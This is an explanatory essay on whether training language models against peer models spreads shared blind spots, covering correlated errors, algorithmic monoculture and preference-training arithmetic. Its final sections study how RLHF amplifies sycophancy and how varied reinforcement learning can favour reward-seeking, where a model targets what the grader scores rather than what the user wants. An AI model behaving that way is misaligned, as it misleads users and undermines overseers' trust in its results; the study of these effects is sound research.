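# Does training AI models against their peers spread shared blind spots?

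## Background: other models as opponents, judges and teachers

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Dozens of companies and research institutes build such models and compete closely. Public league tables rank the models, and developers usually release a new one with a chart of the rivals it beats. They also use existing models to train new ones. An existing model, often a competitor's, may write example answers for the new model, grade its attempts, or produce the answers it has to beat. This saves a lot of human labour, but it also lets one company's model influence another's, and some researchers suspect that it leaves them with the same faults.

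### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, most of it from the web. The resulting model knows a lot but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may write three more, because web pages often list questions together. Post-training is everything developers do next to make the model answer questions, follow instructions and refuse requests it should refuse. This phase is shorter. For the larger of the Olmo 3 models, which the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025, pre-training took about 47 days and post-training about nine, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025). The institute published its data and code for every stage, so outsiders can study details that most companies keep private.

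Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning and moves on to preference training, according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of post-training datasets. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to sample prompts. In the recipe that OpenAI published in 2022, people wrote those answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists as a limitation that these people were not representative of users at large. For Olmo 3, other models wrote most of the answers. Its reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million examples, with text mostly from QwQ-32B, by the Chinese company Alibaba, and R1, by Alibaba's competitor DeepSeek.

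Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Commercial developers seldom disclose how much they distil from rivals. The Olmo team did, and it also described what it filtered out of the borrowed text. It removed answers that mentioned other developers, so that Olmo would not identify itself as someone else's product, and reasoning with too many Chinese characters or with what the team called Chinese political values. A teacher model's answers evidently carry traits besides the skill the developer wants, and filters of this kind catch only the traits that somebody thought to look for.

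Preference training uses preference pairs, which *Value Drifts* (2025) defines as a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the chosen one and less likely to write answers like the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), first uses the pairs to train a separate reward model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The main model then writes new answers, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those the reward model scores highly.

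A model that is too good to gain from copying another model's answers can still learn from the difference between those answers and a weaker model's. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took every chosen answer from Qwen3-32B, another Alibaba model, and every rejected answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a model in the same family about a fiftieth of its size. They didn't check which answer was better, but assumed that the larger model's usually would be. When they trained a development version of Olmo to imitate the Qwen3-32B answers, its average score on a set of benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used the same kind of answers as the chosen halves of pairs, the score rose from 70.3 to 72.9.

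For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, the team added pairs of another kind. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen models, 125,000 that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 from longer conversations. The last stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good answers as it writes them. Simple programs can check a sum or run code, but they can't judge open-ended chat, so the Olmo team had a model, again Qwen3-32B, score each chat answer between 0 and 1.

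### Three jobs for a peer model

A peer model is any other model that a developer uses to train a new one. It can do three jobs. A teacher writes answers that the new model learns to imitate. A judge scores answers or picks the better of two. An opponent supplies answers that the new model must beat in a comparison. One model commonly does more than one job, and Qwen3-32B did two of them for Olmo 3, but each job passes on faults in a different way. The new model can copy a teacher's mistakes directly from its answers. A judge supplies no text to copy, but it fails to penalize the mistakes it misses and rewards any bad habits it is biased toward. A model used only as an opponent passes on the least, because the new model learns from it only whether its own answer won.

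Models can be compared with their peers without being trained. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had pairs of models debate each other and a committee of five leading models vote on the winner, only to rank the contestants. No committee could include a model from the same family as a contestant, so GPT-4 could not judge GPT-3.5. In the same year, a team at Microsoft and Tsinghua University made a similar contest part of training, with peer models serving as opponents, judges and teachers at once.

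### Arena Learning, step by step

The contest was based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. *Arena Learning* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024) estimates that collecting a million human votes takes about a year, while sixteen graphics processors could generate and judge a million simulated battles in nine days.

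Luo and colleagues trained WizardLM-β in two sizes, the smaller starting from Mistral-7B and the larger from Mixtral-8x22B, both made by the French company Mistral. They gathered prompts from public datasets, removed any that were toxic, very short, duplicate, non-English or similar to their test questions, and split the remaining 276,000 at random into nine parts. They briefly fine-tuned the model on 10,000 shared chatbot conversations to produce a starting version for the training loop.

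The target model and its opponents answered the same prompts. The smaller target model faced Cohere's Command R+, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5. The larger one faced OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4-1106-preview, and an earlier WizardLM model. The judge, Meta's Llama3-70B, read the conversation so far and two competing answers, then scored each answer from 1 to 10 with reasons. Model judges often favour whichever answer comes first (or second), so the team ran every contest twice, swapping the answers' positions the second time.

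When the target model clearly lost, it was trained on the winner's answer through supervised fine-tuning. In the first round, the threshold for a clear loss was a gap of three points. Using this threshold cut the data from 30,000 examples to 14,600, yet the resulting model's rating was 70 points higher than with all the data. The improved model then competed on a new part of the prompts, and the winning and losing answers became preference pairs for DPO. A third part supplied pairs for a reward model and a stage of PPO. The resulting model then competed in the next round. Three rounds used all nine parts.

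The method worked by its own measures. The larger model's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 8% before the first round to 22%, 27% and finally 34%, and the smaller model's rose from 6% to 20%. Those figures are flattering because GPT-4o was one of the larger model's training opponents, and Llama3-70B, which had selected the training data, also judged the test. But the smaller model also improved on a test that didn't use Llama3-70B as a judge. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with a fixed answer key, rose from 54 to 66.

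Better opponents helped too. When the smaller model competed against GPT-4o, GPT-4-1106-preview and the earlier WizardLM model in the first round, it ended that round 52 rating points higher than with the usual three opponents. This result gives every developer good reason to choose the strongest opponents available, so they would all end up choosing the same few models.

Luo and colleagues also counted where their training data came from. Over three rounds, the smaller model was fine-tuned on 33,700 answers, all written by its opponents, with half from Command R+ and most of the rest from Qwen. Opponents also wrote 49,000 of the 54,000 chosen answers in its preference pairs, and the model itself wrote the other 5,000. So most of what the paper presents as competition was distillation, with a contest used to select which answers to distil.

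The paper reports ratings, win rates and benchmark scores, but does not measure whether WizardLM-β came to resemble the models it fought. The closest it comes is a chart in which the smaller model's ratings in eight subject areas climb towards those of Qwen and Command R+, but two models can have equal ratings and fail on different prompts. A test of resemblance would have compared WizardLM-β's mistakes with those of Command R+, prompt by prompt, before and after training. The authors warn that a judge which fails to imitate human evaluators could compromise both the rankings and the training data. Another weakness of the training loop is that if the target and all its opponents make the same mistake, and the judge misses it too, no model clearly loses and the prompt never becomes a fine-tuning example.

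### Blind spots, correlated errors and monoculture

A gap like that is a blind spot, a class of cases that a model gets wrong without its training or checks revealing the failure. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) uses the term for errors that a checker never catches, however many times it looks. A blind spot lasts because the people or models that might have found it share it, whereas an ordinary weakness, such as bad arithmetic, shows up in the first test that includes arithmetic.

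Two models have correlated errors when they fail on the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent. A stricter definition also requires them to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the stricter definition on multiple-choice tests. The distinction matters because when two models give different wrong answers, their disagreement can alert someone to the problem.

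Algorithmic monoculture is a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field sown with one crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal study of the idea to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can be the best choice for each employer individually but leave everyone worse off when all employers use it. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues later proposed the component-sharing hypothesis: systems that share components, such as training data or an underlying model, will tend to fail the same people.

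That last result is called outcome homogenisation, meaning that the same people or cases get the bad outcome from every system that assesses them. In hiring, for example, suppose twenty firms each interview the top quarter of the same pool of applicants. If the firms rank people independently, the chance that all twenty reject a given applicant is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. If all twenty use the same model and job description, they produce the same ranking, and 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere, even though each firm rejects the same share of applicants as before.

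### What correlation does to a second opinion

Developers often have one model check another's work for mistakes. This helps less when the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models each get a share p of questions wrong. Write ρ (the Greek letter rho) for the correlation between their errors: 0 if the errors are independent, 1 if the models always fail together. By definition ρ is the covariance of the errors, which equals the chance that both are wrong minus p², divided by the variance, which is p(1 − p). Rearranging gives

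P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each model's error rate p is 10% and their errors are independent, both models are wrong on 1% of questions. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of questions (1% plus half of 9%). Han applies the same relation to a checker's two verdicts on one wrong answer.

Suppose the second model checks 1,000 answers from the first, 100 of which are wrong. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model also gets 10 of those 100 questions wrong and can flag the other 90. At a correlation of 0.5, it gets 55 wrong and can flag only 45, even though its overall accuracy is the same. The table repeats this calculation for other correlations. It assumes that each question has two possible answers, so two wrong models always agree.

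| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Errors missed by the second model, per 100 | Questions on which the two agree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 | 86% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 | 91% | 6.0% |
| 0.68 | 7.1% | 71 | 94% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100 | 100% | 10.0% |

The last two columns show that as the correlation rises, the models agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A developer who tracked only the rate of disagreement would wrongly conclude that things were improving. A less accurate checker can also be the better choice if its errors are independent of the first model's. A checker that errs 20% of the time, independently of the first model, misses 20 of every 100 errors the first model makes, while the more accurate checker with a correlation of 0.5 misses 55.

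Measured correlations fall well within the table's range. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, judge pairs of answers where the better one was already known. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. (The formula, with an error rate of 8%, gives 7.4.) *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) finds a correlation of about 0.68 between separate runs of the same model on forecasting questions. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the correlation between the three companies' models is surprisingly close to the correlation between runs of a single model. Hossain and colleagues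 say that their experiment does not identify the cause.

Adding more checkers of the same kind helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. Han works through a case in which half of a model's answers are wrong and each check lets 30% of the wrong ones through. After five independent checks, 0.24% of the surviving answers would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between the checks, 4.7% are wrong, because an error that has passed four checks is probably one that this kind of checker tends to miss. If the checkers share a blind spot, extra checks eventually do nothing. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and no available checker can detect 20 of its 100 errors. Even if the checkers catch the other 80 errors and pass every correct answer, 20 of the 920 answers that pass will be wrong, or 2.2%, however many checks are added.

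Every such correlation measures how much errors overlap, but not why. If no model misses the easy half of a set of questions, and each model independently misses 20% of the hard half, then each is wrong 10% of the time overall. Any two models are both wrong on 2% of questions, twice the 1% predicted by multiplying their error rates, and ρ is 0.11. This correlation comes entirely from differences in question difficulty, since the models share no data, judge or teacher.

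Researchers therefore need a null model, a baseline assumption about how often independent models would agree, before they can say that real models agree too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of monoculture "can virtually disappear" depending on which baseline, models and questions the analyst chooses.

The dispute is over whether training models against their peers makes them behave alike and fail on the same cases. Some think it does, because across much of the industry the same few models write the examples, judge the answers and set the standard to beat. Others attribute the correlation to causes that would exist even if models never trained or judged one another, such as common web text, similar methods and hard questions. They add that competition gives developers a reason to make their models different. A third view is that the effect depends on the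 other model's role. Copying a teacher's text could pass on much of its behavior, relying on a judge could leave common faults in place, and competing with an opponent might have little effect by itself.

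## The view that training against peers spreads shared blind spots

The argument has three premises: developers build their models from many of the same parts, models with the same parts fail on the same cases, and a training signal that comes from other models can't correct a fault that all of them miss. If all three are true, models could keep improving on every test their developers run and still have the same faults. The third premise is mostly arithmetic, but the first two depend on what developers and language models do, so only evidence can settle them.

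### Developers build from the same parts

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists what today's models have in common: overlapping pre-training data, nearly identical architectures, similar post-training recipes and, more recently, distillation. It raises the concern that a defect in one large model could pass unnoticed to every model distilled from it. The list is the paper's motivation for the research, not one of its findings.

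Published recipes support at least the part about post-training. Tülu 3, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on preference data built from 271,000 prompts. Models such as Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B answered the prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of about $10,000, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o also served as an opponent in Arena Learning, so one company's model influenced two unrelated projects. Both projects are unusually open, though, and companies with strong models of their own may rely less on other companies' models.

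Developers also make similar choices out of habit. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) distinguish choices developers make because they know the effect from conventional choices, which developers make out of convenience or for lack of an alternative. For example, a developer might adopt a popular model or its usual settings without testing whether they suit the task. Ganesh et al. argue that conventional choices make different developers' models behave alike, though no developer intended it.

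### Why each firm picks the same tool

Developers could also converge on one tool because it is the best. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used a model of hiring to show how this can leave everyone worse off. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, the same to both firms, but the firms see only rankings that contain errors. A firm can have its own evaluator rank the candidates, with errors independent of the other firm's, or it can use a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives every customer the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

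Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 points to the firm that hires them. The Mallows model, one of the error models Kleinberg and Raghavan use, makes the probability of a ranking proportional to φ^(−d), where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and a higher φ means greater accuracy. If each firm's evaluator has a φ of 2, it produces the correct order with probability 8/21, each of the two orders with one wrong pair with probability 4/21, each of the two with two wrong pairs with probability 2/21, and the exact reverse with probability 1/21. If the algorithm has a φ of 2.15, it puts the best candidate first 59.5% of the time, compared with 57.1% for an evaluator. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

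| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.6 | 61.7 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms use it. Each then gets 61.7, less than the 62.1 it would have had if the algorithm had never been invented. The loss comes from candidates whom both firms overlook. The algorithm ranks the best candidate last 12.9% of the time, and then neither firm hires that person. With separate evaluators, both firms miss the best candidate 11.6% of the time, because the second firm often catches the first firm's mistake.

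The general proof requires two conditions. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each list must still be better, on average, than the next candidate on that list. The other is that a firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

Now suppose the rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as an evaluator, the firm does better with its own evaluator, because an independent assessment of the remaining candidates is worth more than repeating the rival's. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm does better with the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the two options are equally good. At that point, a firm that shares the algorithm with its rival does only as well as it would by using its evaluator while the rival used the algorithm. It would do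 better if both used evaluators, because the rival would leave better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore be better off without the algorithm. If the algorithm is then made slightly more accurate, each firm has a strict reason to adopt it, even though both are still worse off than if neither did.

The loss is usually small. It is 0.7% in the example, and Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case with a loss of about 4% and one with three firms in which each firm's average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. There is no loss under Plackett–Luce, another standard model of ranking errors. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that, for any number of firms and rankings, the best achievable total is at most twice what firms get when each acts in its own interest. But their proof assumes that every source is more likely to put two candidates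 in the right order than in the wrong one. A source with a blind spot violates that assumption because it is reliably wrong about some candidates. They show that the guarantee weakens as the violations grow, and that in the extreme the loss has no limit.

Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that the 2021 model compares a shared algorithm with evaluators whose errors are independent, whereas real evaluators share biases. They add that a shared system can combine many opinions. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms did best when they all used the average of everyone's estimates, better even than when each used its own. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could build such a system in practice.

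Only part of the hiring model applies to language models. When one employer hires a candidate, others can't, but two developers can both train on the same good answer, so sharing a judge doesn't automatically hurt them. The incentive to share does apply, because if one judge is slightly more accurate than the others, each developer has a reason to use it, even if all of them then inherit its mistakes. This would hurt users when they ask a second assistant for help with something the first got wrong and the second gets it wrong too.

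### Do shared parts produce shared failures?

Both firms in the hiring model can buy the very same ranking. Language models from different developers are distinct systems with some parts in common, which is the case that the component-sharing hypothesis covers. To test it, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, divided the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate that independent systems would produce:

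H = P(every system fails the same person) ÷ (failure rate of system 1 × failure rate of system 2 × …)

If two systems each fail 10% of people and both fail the same 3%, H is 3. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance. H also depends on accuracy. For two systems with the same failure rate p and an error correlation of ρ, H equals 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p. At a correlation of 0.5, H is 5.5 if each system fails 10% of the time and 50.5 if each fails 1% of the time. Comparisons are therefore most reliable between sets of systems with similar error rates.

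Bommasani and colleagues tested how sharing training data affects simple classifiers, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks. With US census records, for example, separate classifiers predicted whether a person had a job, their income relative to the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. Either all the classifiers learned from the same people's records, or each learned from a separate random sample of the same population. Sharing records generally raised H but barely changed error rates, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the increase.

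There were exceptions, and the gap closed as the samples grew, because large random samples from one population are nearly interchangeable. Developers may therefore gain little independence by collecting their own web text. Their collections are enormous and come from the same web, which could make their models alike even if no developer ever used a peer model.

The tests of shared foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results. For images, the researchers built classifiers that detected earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on a huge collection of captioned images, and others were trained from scratch. Contrary to the hypothesis, the classifiers trained from scratch had the most overlap, not the least. The researchers suggest that these classifiers all picked up the quirks of the celebrity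 photographs because they had seen nothing else, and that CLIP's broader training protected the others.

The prediction held among the classifiers that did use CLIP. Those that left CLIP unchanged and trained only a final layer shared more failures than those that adjusted the whole model. Leaving the shared model unchanged also produced the most overlap in failures in text classification with RoBERTa, an early language model. But a method that kept 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters fixed produced about as much overlap as one that could change all of them, so the number of shared parameters is evidently a poor predictor of how many failures models share.

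These classifiers were small and did different tasks, so they are weak evidence about two chatbots answering the same question. For language models, Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer or architecture predicts shared errors, but so does accuracy. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied language models as traders in financial markets, found that having the same provider had no effect. Failures were more strongly correlated between two capable models from different companies than between two weak models from one company. A supporter of the view could reply that capable models probably have the most data and teachers in common, whichever company made them. That is possible, but it can't be established just by knowing which company made each model.

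Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured similarity in the text itself by running a compression program on 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. If two models have similar habits of phrasing and structure, the program can use patterns in one model's answers to shorten the other's. Pairs of models whose text had less in common also made fewer of the same errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. Agreement on wrong answers, where 0 is chance, averaged 0.086 for these pairs and 0.167 for the most similar pairs. The overall relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after adjusting for ability and for similarity in meaning. The result supports the idea that models which produce text in similar ways fail in similar ways, but it can't show whether a shared teacher, a shared judge or the web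 made them similar.

### What a comparison can correct

Suppose a judge compares two answers, and some answers contain a particular fault, such as an invented citation. Let q be the score that an answer earns for everything else, let f be 1 if it contains the fault and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be the number of points that the judge deducts for the fault. The difference between the two scores is

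(q₁ − q₂) − c(f₁ − f₂).

The fault affects the result only through the last term. That term is 0 if the judge misses the fault, because c is then 0. It is also 0 if both answers contain the fault, because f₁ − f₂ is then 0, however severely the judge penalises it. If only one answer has the fault, the comparison favours the clean answer when the judge deducts points for the fault, and the faulty answer when the judge rewards it, which makes c negative.

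Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far such preferences move a model. They were studying sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but their result applies to any trait. They consider training that raises a model's average reward while penalising it for moving too far from where it started. The ideal result multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the total to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β sets how hard training pushes. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over answers with the fault, and m₀ the average over answers without it. Then, for any one prompt,

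odds of the fault after training = odds before training × m₁/m₀.

The table shows what happens when the judge's scores halve the odds, leave them alone or double them.

| How the judge scores the fault | m₁/m₀ | Fault in 10% of answers | Fault in 99% of answers | Fault in every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises it | 0.5 | falls to 5.3% | falls to 98.0% | stays at 100% |
| Misses it | 1 | stays at 10% | stays at 99% | stays at 100% |
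| Rewards it | 2 | rises to 18.2% | rises to 99.5% | stays at 100% |

The last column is the core of the argument. If every answer a model produces has a fault, even a good judge can't remove it, because there is no better answer to reward. Progress is still slow when 99% of the answers have the fault. If the model's own answers compete in pairs, only about 2% of the pairs contain one faulty answer and one clean one, and Shapira and colleagues show that only these mixed pairs teach a reward model to prefer one kind of answer to the other.

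Competing against a different model is better than self-play when the trained model always makes a mistake that its rival never makes. Every contest then pairs an answer that contains the mistake with one that doesn't, and training on those pairs can teach the model what to change. This advantage disappears if the rival makes the same mistake, or if training uses only the result of the contest and not the rival's text. With only the result, the model learns that it lost but has no example of a winning answer, because all of its own answers contain the mistake.

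The judge can also spread a fault that it doesn't detect. The middle row of the table assumes that faulty and clean answers are equally good in other ways. If answers with invented citations tend to sound more confident, and the judge rewards confidence, then m₁ is larger than m₀ and the fault spreads as if the judge had rewarded it directly.

Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect with prompts in which the user holds a false belief. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. They trace the bias to the people whose preferences reward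 models learn from, and see this as a reason to consider feedback from models or written rules. The theory therefore doesn't show that a peer model is a worse judge than a person, since either would leave its own blind spots uncorrected.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. If training removes invented citations from answers about history, they may also become rarer in answers about law, even if every legal answer had one before. A fault that looks permanent in the table could therefore disappear in practice, provided that some answers to other prompts lack it and the judge prefers those answers.

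### Copying the winner

Fine-tuning on the winner's answer works differently, because it also teaches the model faults that had nothing to do with the win. If the judge misses a fault that appears in 30% of the winning answers, training pulls the model towards showing that fault in 30% of its own answers, even if it showed it in none before.

To compare copying with preference training, Geng and colleagues used a harmless trait, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Their starting model, Llama-3.2-3B, averaged 5.9 per answer.

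| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Copy answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Copy answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Copy answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 3 | 6.1 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |

When both answers in a pair had three headings, the model barely changed, as expected from the cancelling term. When the preferred answer had one more heading than the other, the model turned nearly every word into a heading, far beyond anything in its training data. Training the model to copy examples moved it towards them, although it overshot when the examples had nine headings. If headings were a fault, preference training would have left the fault almost unchanged when both answers had it equally, and made it extreme when the judge slightly favoured it.

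The same paper also weakens the case for convergence. Geng and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's strong peer models and its GPT-4o judge with two small models of unequal size, paired as the Qwen models were in Olmo 3. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks. Developers may therefore need the same few leading models less than the hiring model implies. But the two small models came from one family, and any fault that both have to the same degree also cancels out when they are compared.

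### Adding more judges

One reward model may catch a fault that another misses. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with groups of five reward models. Some groups combined models from separate pre-training runs, while others used models from the same run that differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning. Choosing summaries with a single reward model beat the starting model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with groups from one pre-training run and 90% with the more independent groups from separate runs.

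The reward models still failed where they agreed. When the team trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All five reward models scored these habits highly, so averaging their scores didn't prevent them. The experiment is an extreme case, because all the reward models were trained on the same preference data and pre-trained on text from the same collection. Judges from rival companies should differ more. How much a panel of them can correct depends on the size of that difference, which has to be measured in real models.

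The arithmetic of comparisons holds for any judge and any fault, so the argument about peer training depends on facts about language models. It holds only if judges miss the same faults that the models they train already have, and miss them more often than human judges would. Opponents must also share those faults, so that answers without them seldom appear in the contests, and copying must pass on specific errors, not just style. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem explains why developers might choose the same peers, but it can't establish that any of these conditions hold. The classifiers that Bommasani and colleagues tested are too unlike today's chatbots to settle the question.

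## The view that other causes explain the likeness, and that rivalry can make models differ

Two models can make the same mistakes even if neither developer has used the other's model. Both probably learned from much the same web text, by similar methods, and on questions with one right answer, every improvement brings them closer to the same response. On this view, peer training adds little to a similarity that would exist anyway. A second view, which doesn't depend on the first, is that competition between companies pushes models apart, because a product that repeats its rivals' answers is worth less to users.

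### Convergence without contact

The best-known version of the first position is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. To process an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, a model converts it into a list of numbers called a representation. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it, the hypothesis is that models' representations converge as the models grow and improve, whatever their design and whether they learn from text or images. The representation they converge on is supposed to reflect the statistical structure of the world. The name refers to Plato's view that the things people see are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

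Researchers test the idea by giving two models the same items and comparing which items each model places close together. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a photo of a beagle are a spaniel, a wolf and a fox in one model, and a spaniel, a wolf and a cat in the other. The models share two of the three neighbours, so their overlap on that photo is 67%. The pair's score is the average overlap across many items. The method also works for an image model and a language model, if one gets photos and the other gets their captions. More capable models tended to score higher, which supported the hypothesis.

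Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making a network deeper or wider can raise its similarity scores with other networks even if they have nothing more in common. They propose correcting for this with a null model, which means shuffling the data to remove any real correspondence, computing the score again, and counting only what exceeds the shuffled result. With this correction, most of the convergence disappeared from global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of items at once. Neighbour overlap still rose with scale, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes in its review of the dispute. Gröger and colleagues' narrower claim, which they named after Aristotle, is that larger models are more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how close they place them.

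The correction is disputed. Each layer of a model has its own representations, and researchers often compare all the layers and keep the highest score. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that correcting for this selection can by itself remove the global trend, so whether models converge globally is still an open question.

Some of the similarity doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a score of 0.864 for untrained models, whose parameters are still random, and 0.612 for trained ones, on one global measure where 1 is a perfect match. A shared architecture was enough to make the untrained models similar, and training made them less so. The trained models, which had 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, were most similar in the early layers that process the input, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. But the similarity didn't extend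 to how they reasoned, so it doesn't show that they reached the same wrong answers.

None of these scores counts shared mistakes, and what the hypothesis implies about mistakes depends on what the models are converging towards. If they are converging on an accurate picture of the world, they should make fewer errors and share only the few that remain. If they are converging on a picture of their training data, they will also share whatever is wrong with the data. When most web pages about a medieval king give the wrong year of birth, two models with no contact will probably both repeat it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of what they observe, but objects to treating this as evidence of a single underlying reality. It adds that some of the measured alignment may be spurious. The argument about blind spots requires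 only a shared statistical model, since one learned from the same flawed text would produce shared errors.

### The same flaw from separate training runs

Different developers' models could also acquire the same flaw during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in this stage make a trait more or less common. A trait is any property that only some of a model's answers have. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and does it, whether or not the user wanted it.

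*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks traits with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in the trait's share = Cov(w, z) ÷ (average w),

where z is 1 for an answer that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and w is the weight that training gives the answer. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to get more weight.

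Suppose a model considers how the grader will score it in 30% of its attempts at coding problems. These attempts pass 60% of the time and the others 50%. If each attempt is weighted by its chance of passing, the average weight is 0.53 and the covariance between weight and habit is 0.021. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives a rise of 4 points, so the model considers the grader in 34% of attempts after one round of training. If the pass rates stay the same, this share reaches 73% after ten rounds. A second developer whose model starts with the same habit and the same pass rates will get the same result without ever seeing the first developer's model.

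The trait doesn't have to cause the reward, as with invented citations that come with a confident tone. In a simulation for the same paper, traits became more common if they merely tended to accompany rewarded actions, and rarer if they tended to accompany unrewarded ones. A trait that never appeared could not become more or less common.

A trick that works on only one kind of problem gets less practice as training becomes more varied. If a developer trains a model on 10,000 problems split evenly among ten kinds, the trick has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. With 1,000 kinds, it has ten. Working out what the grader rewards can help with all 10,000 problems in both cases. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives this as one reason why training might favour a single goal that applies everywhere. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate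 by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. Variety should also favour skills that everyone wants, such as careful arithmetic, so the argument doesn't imply that varied training makes models worse overall.

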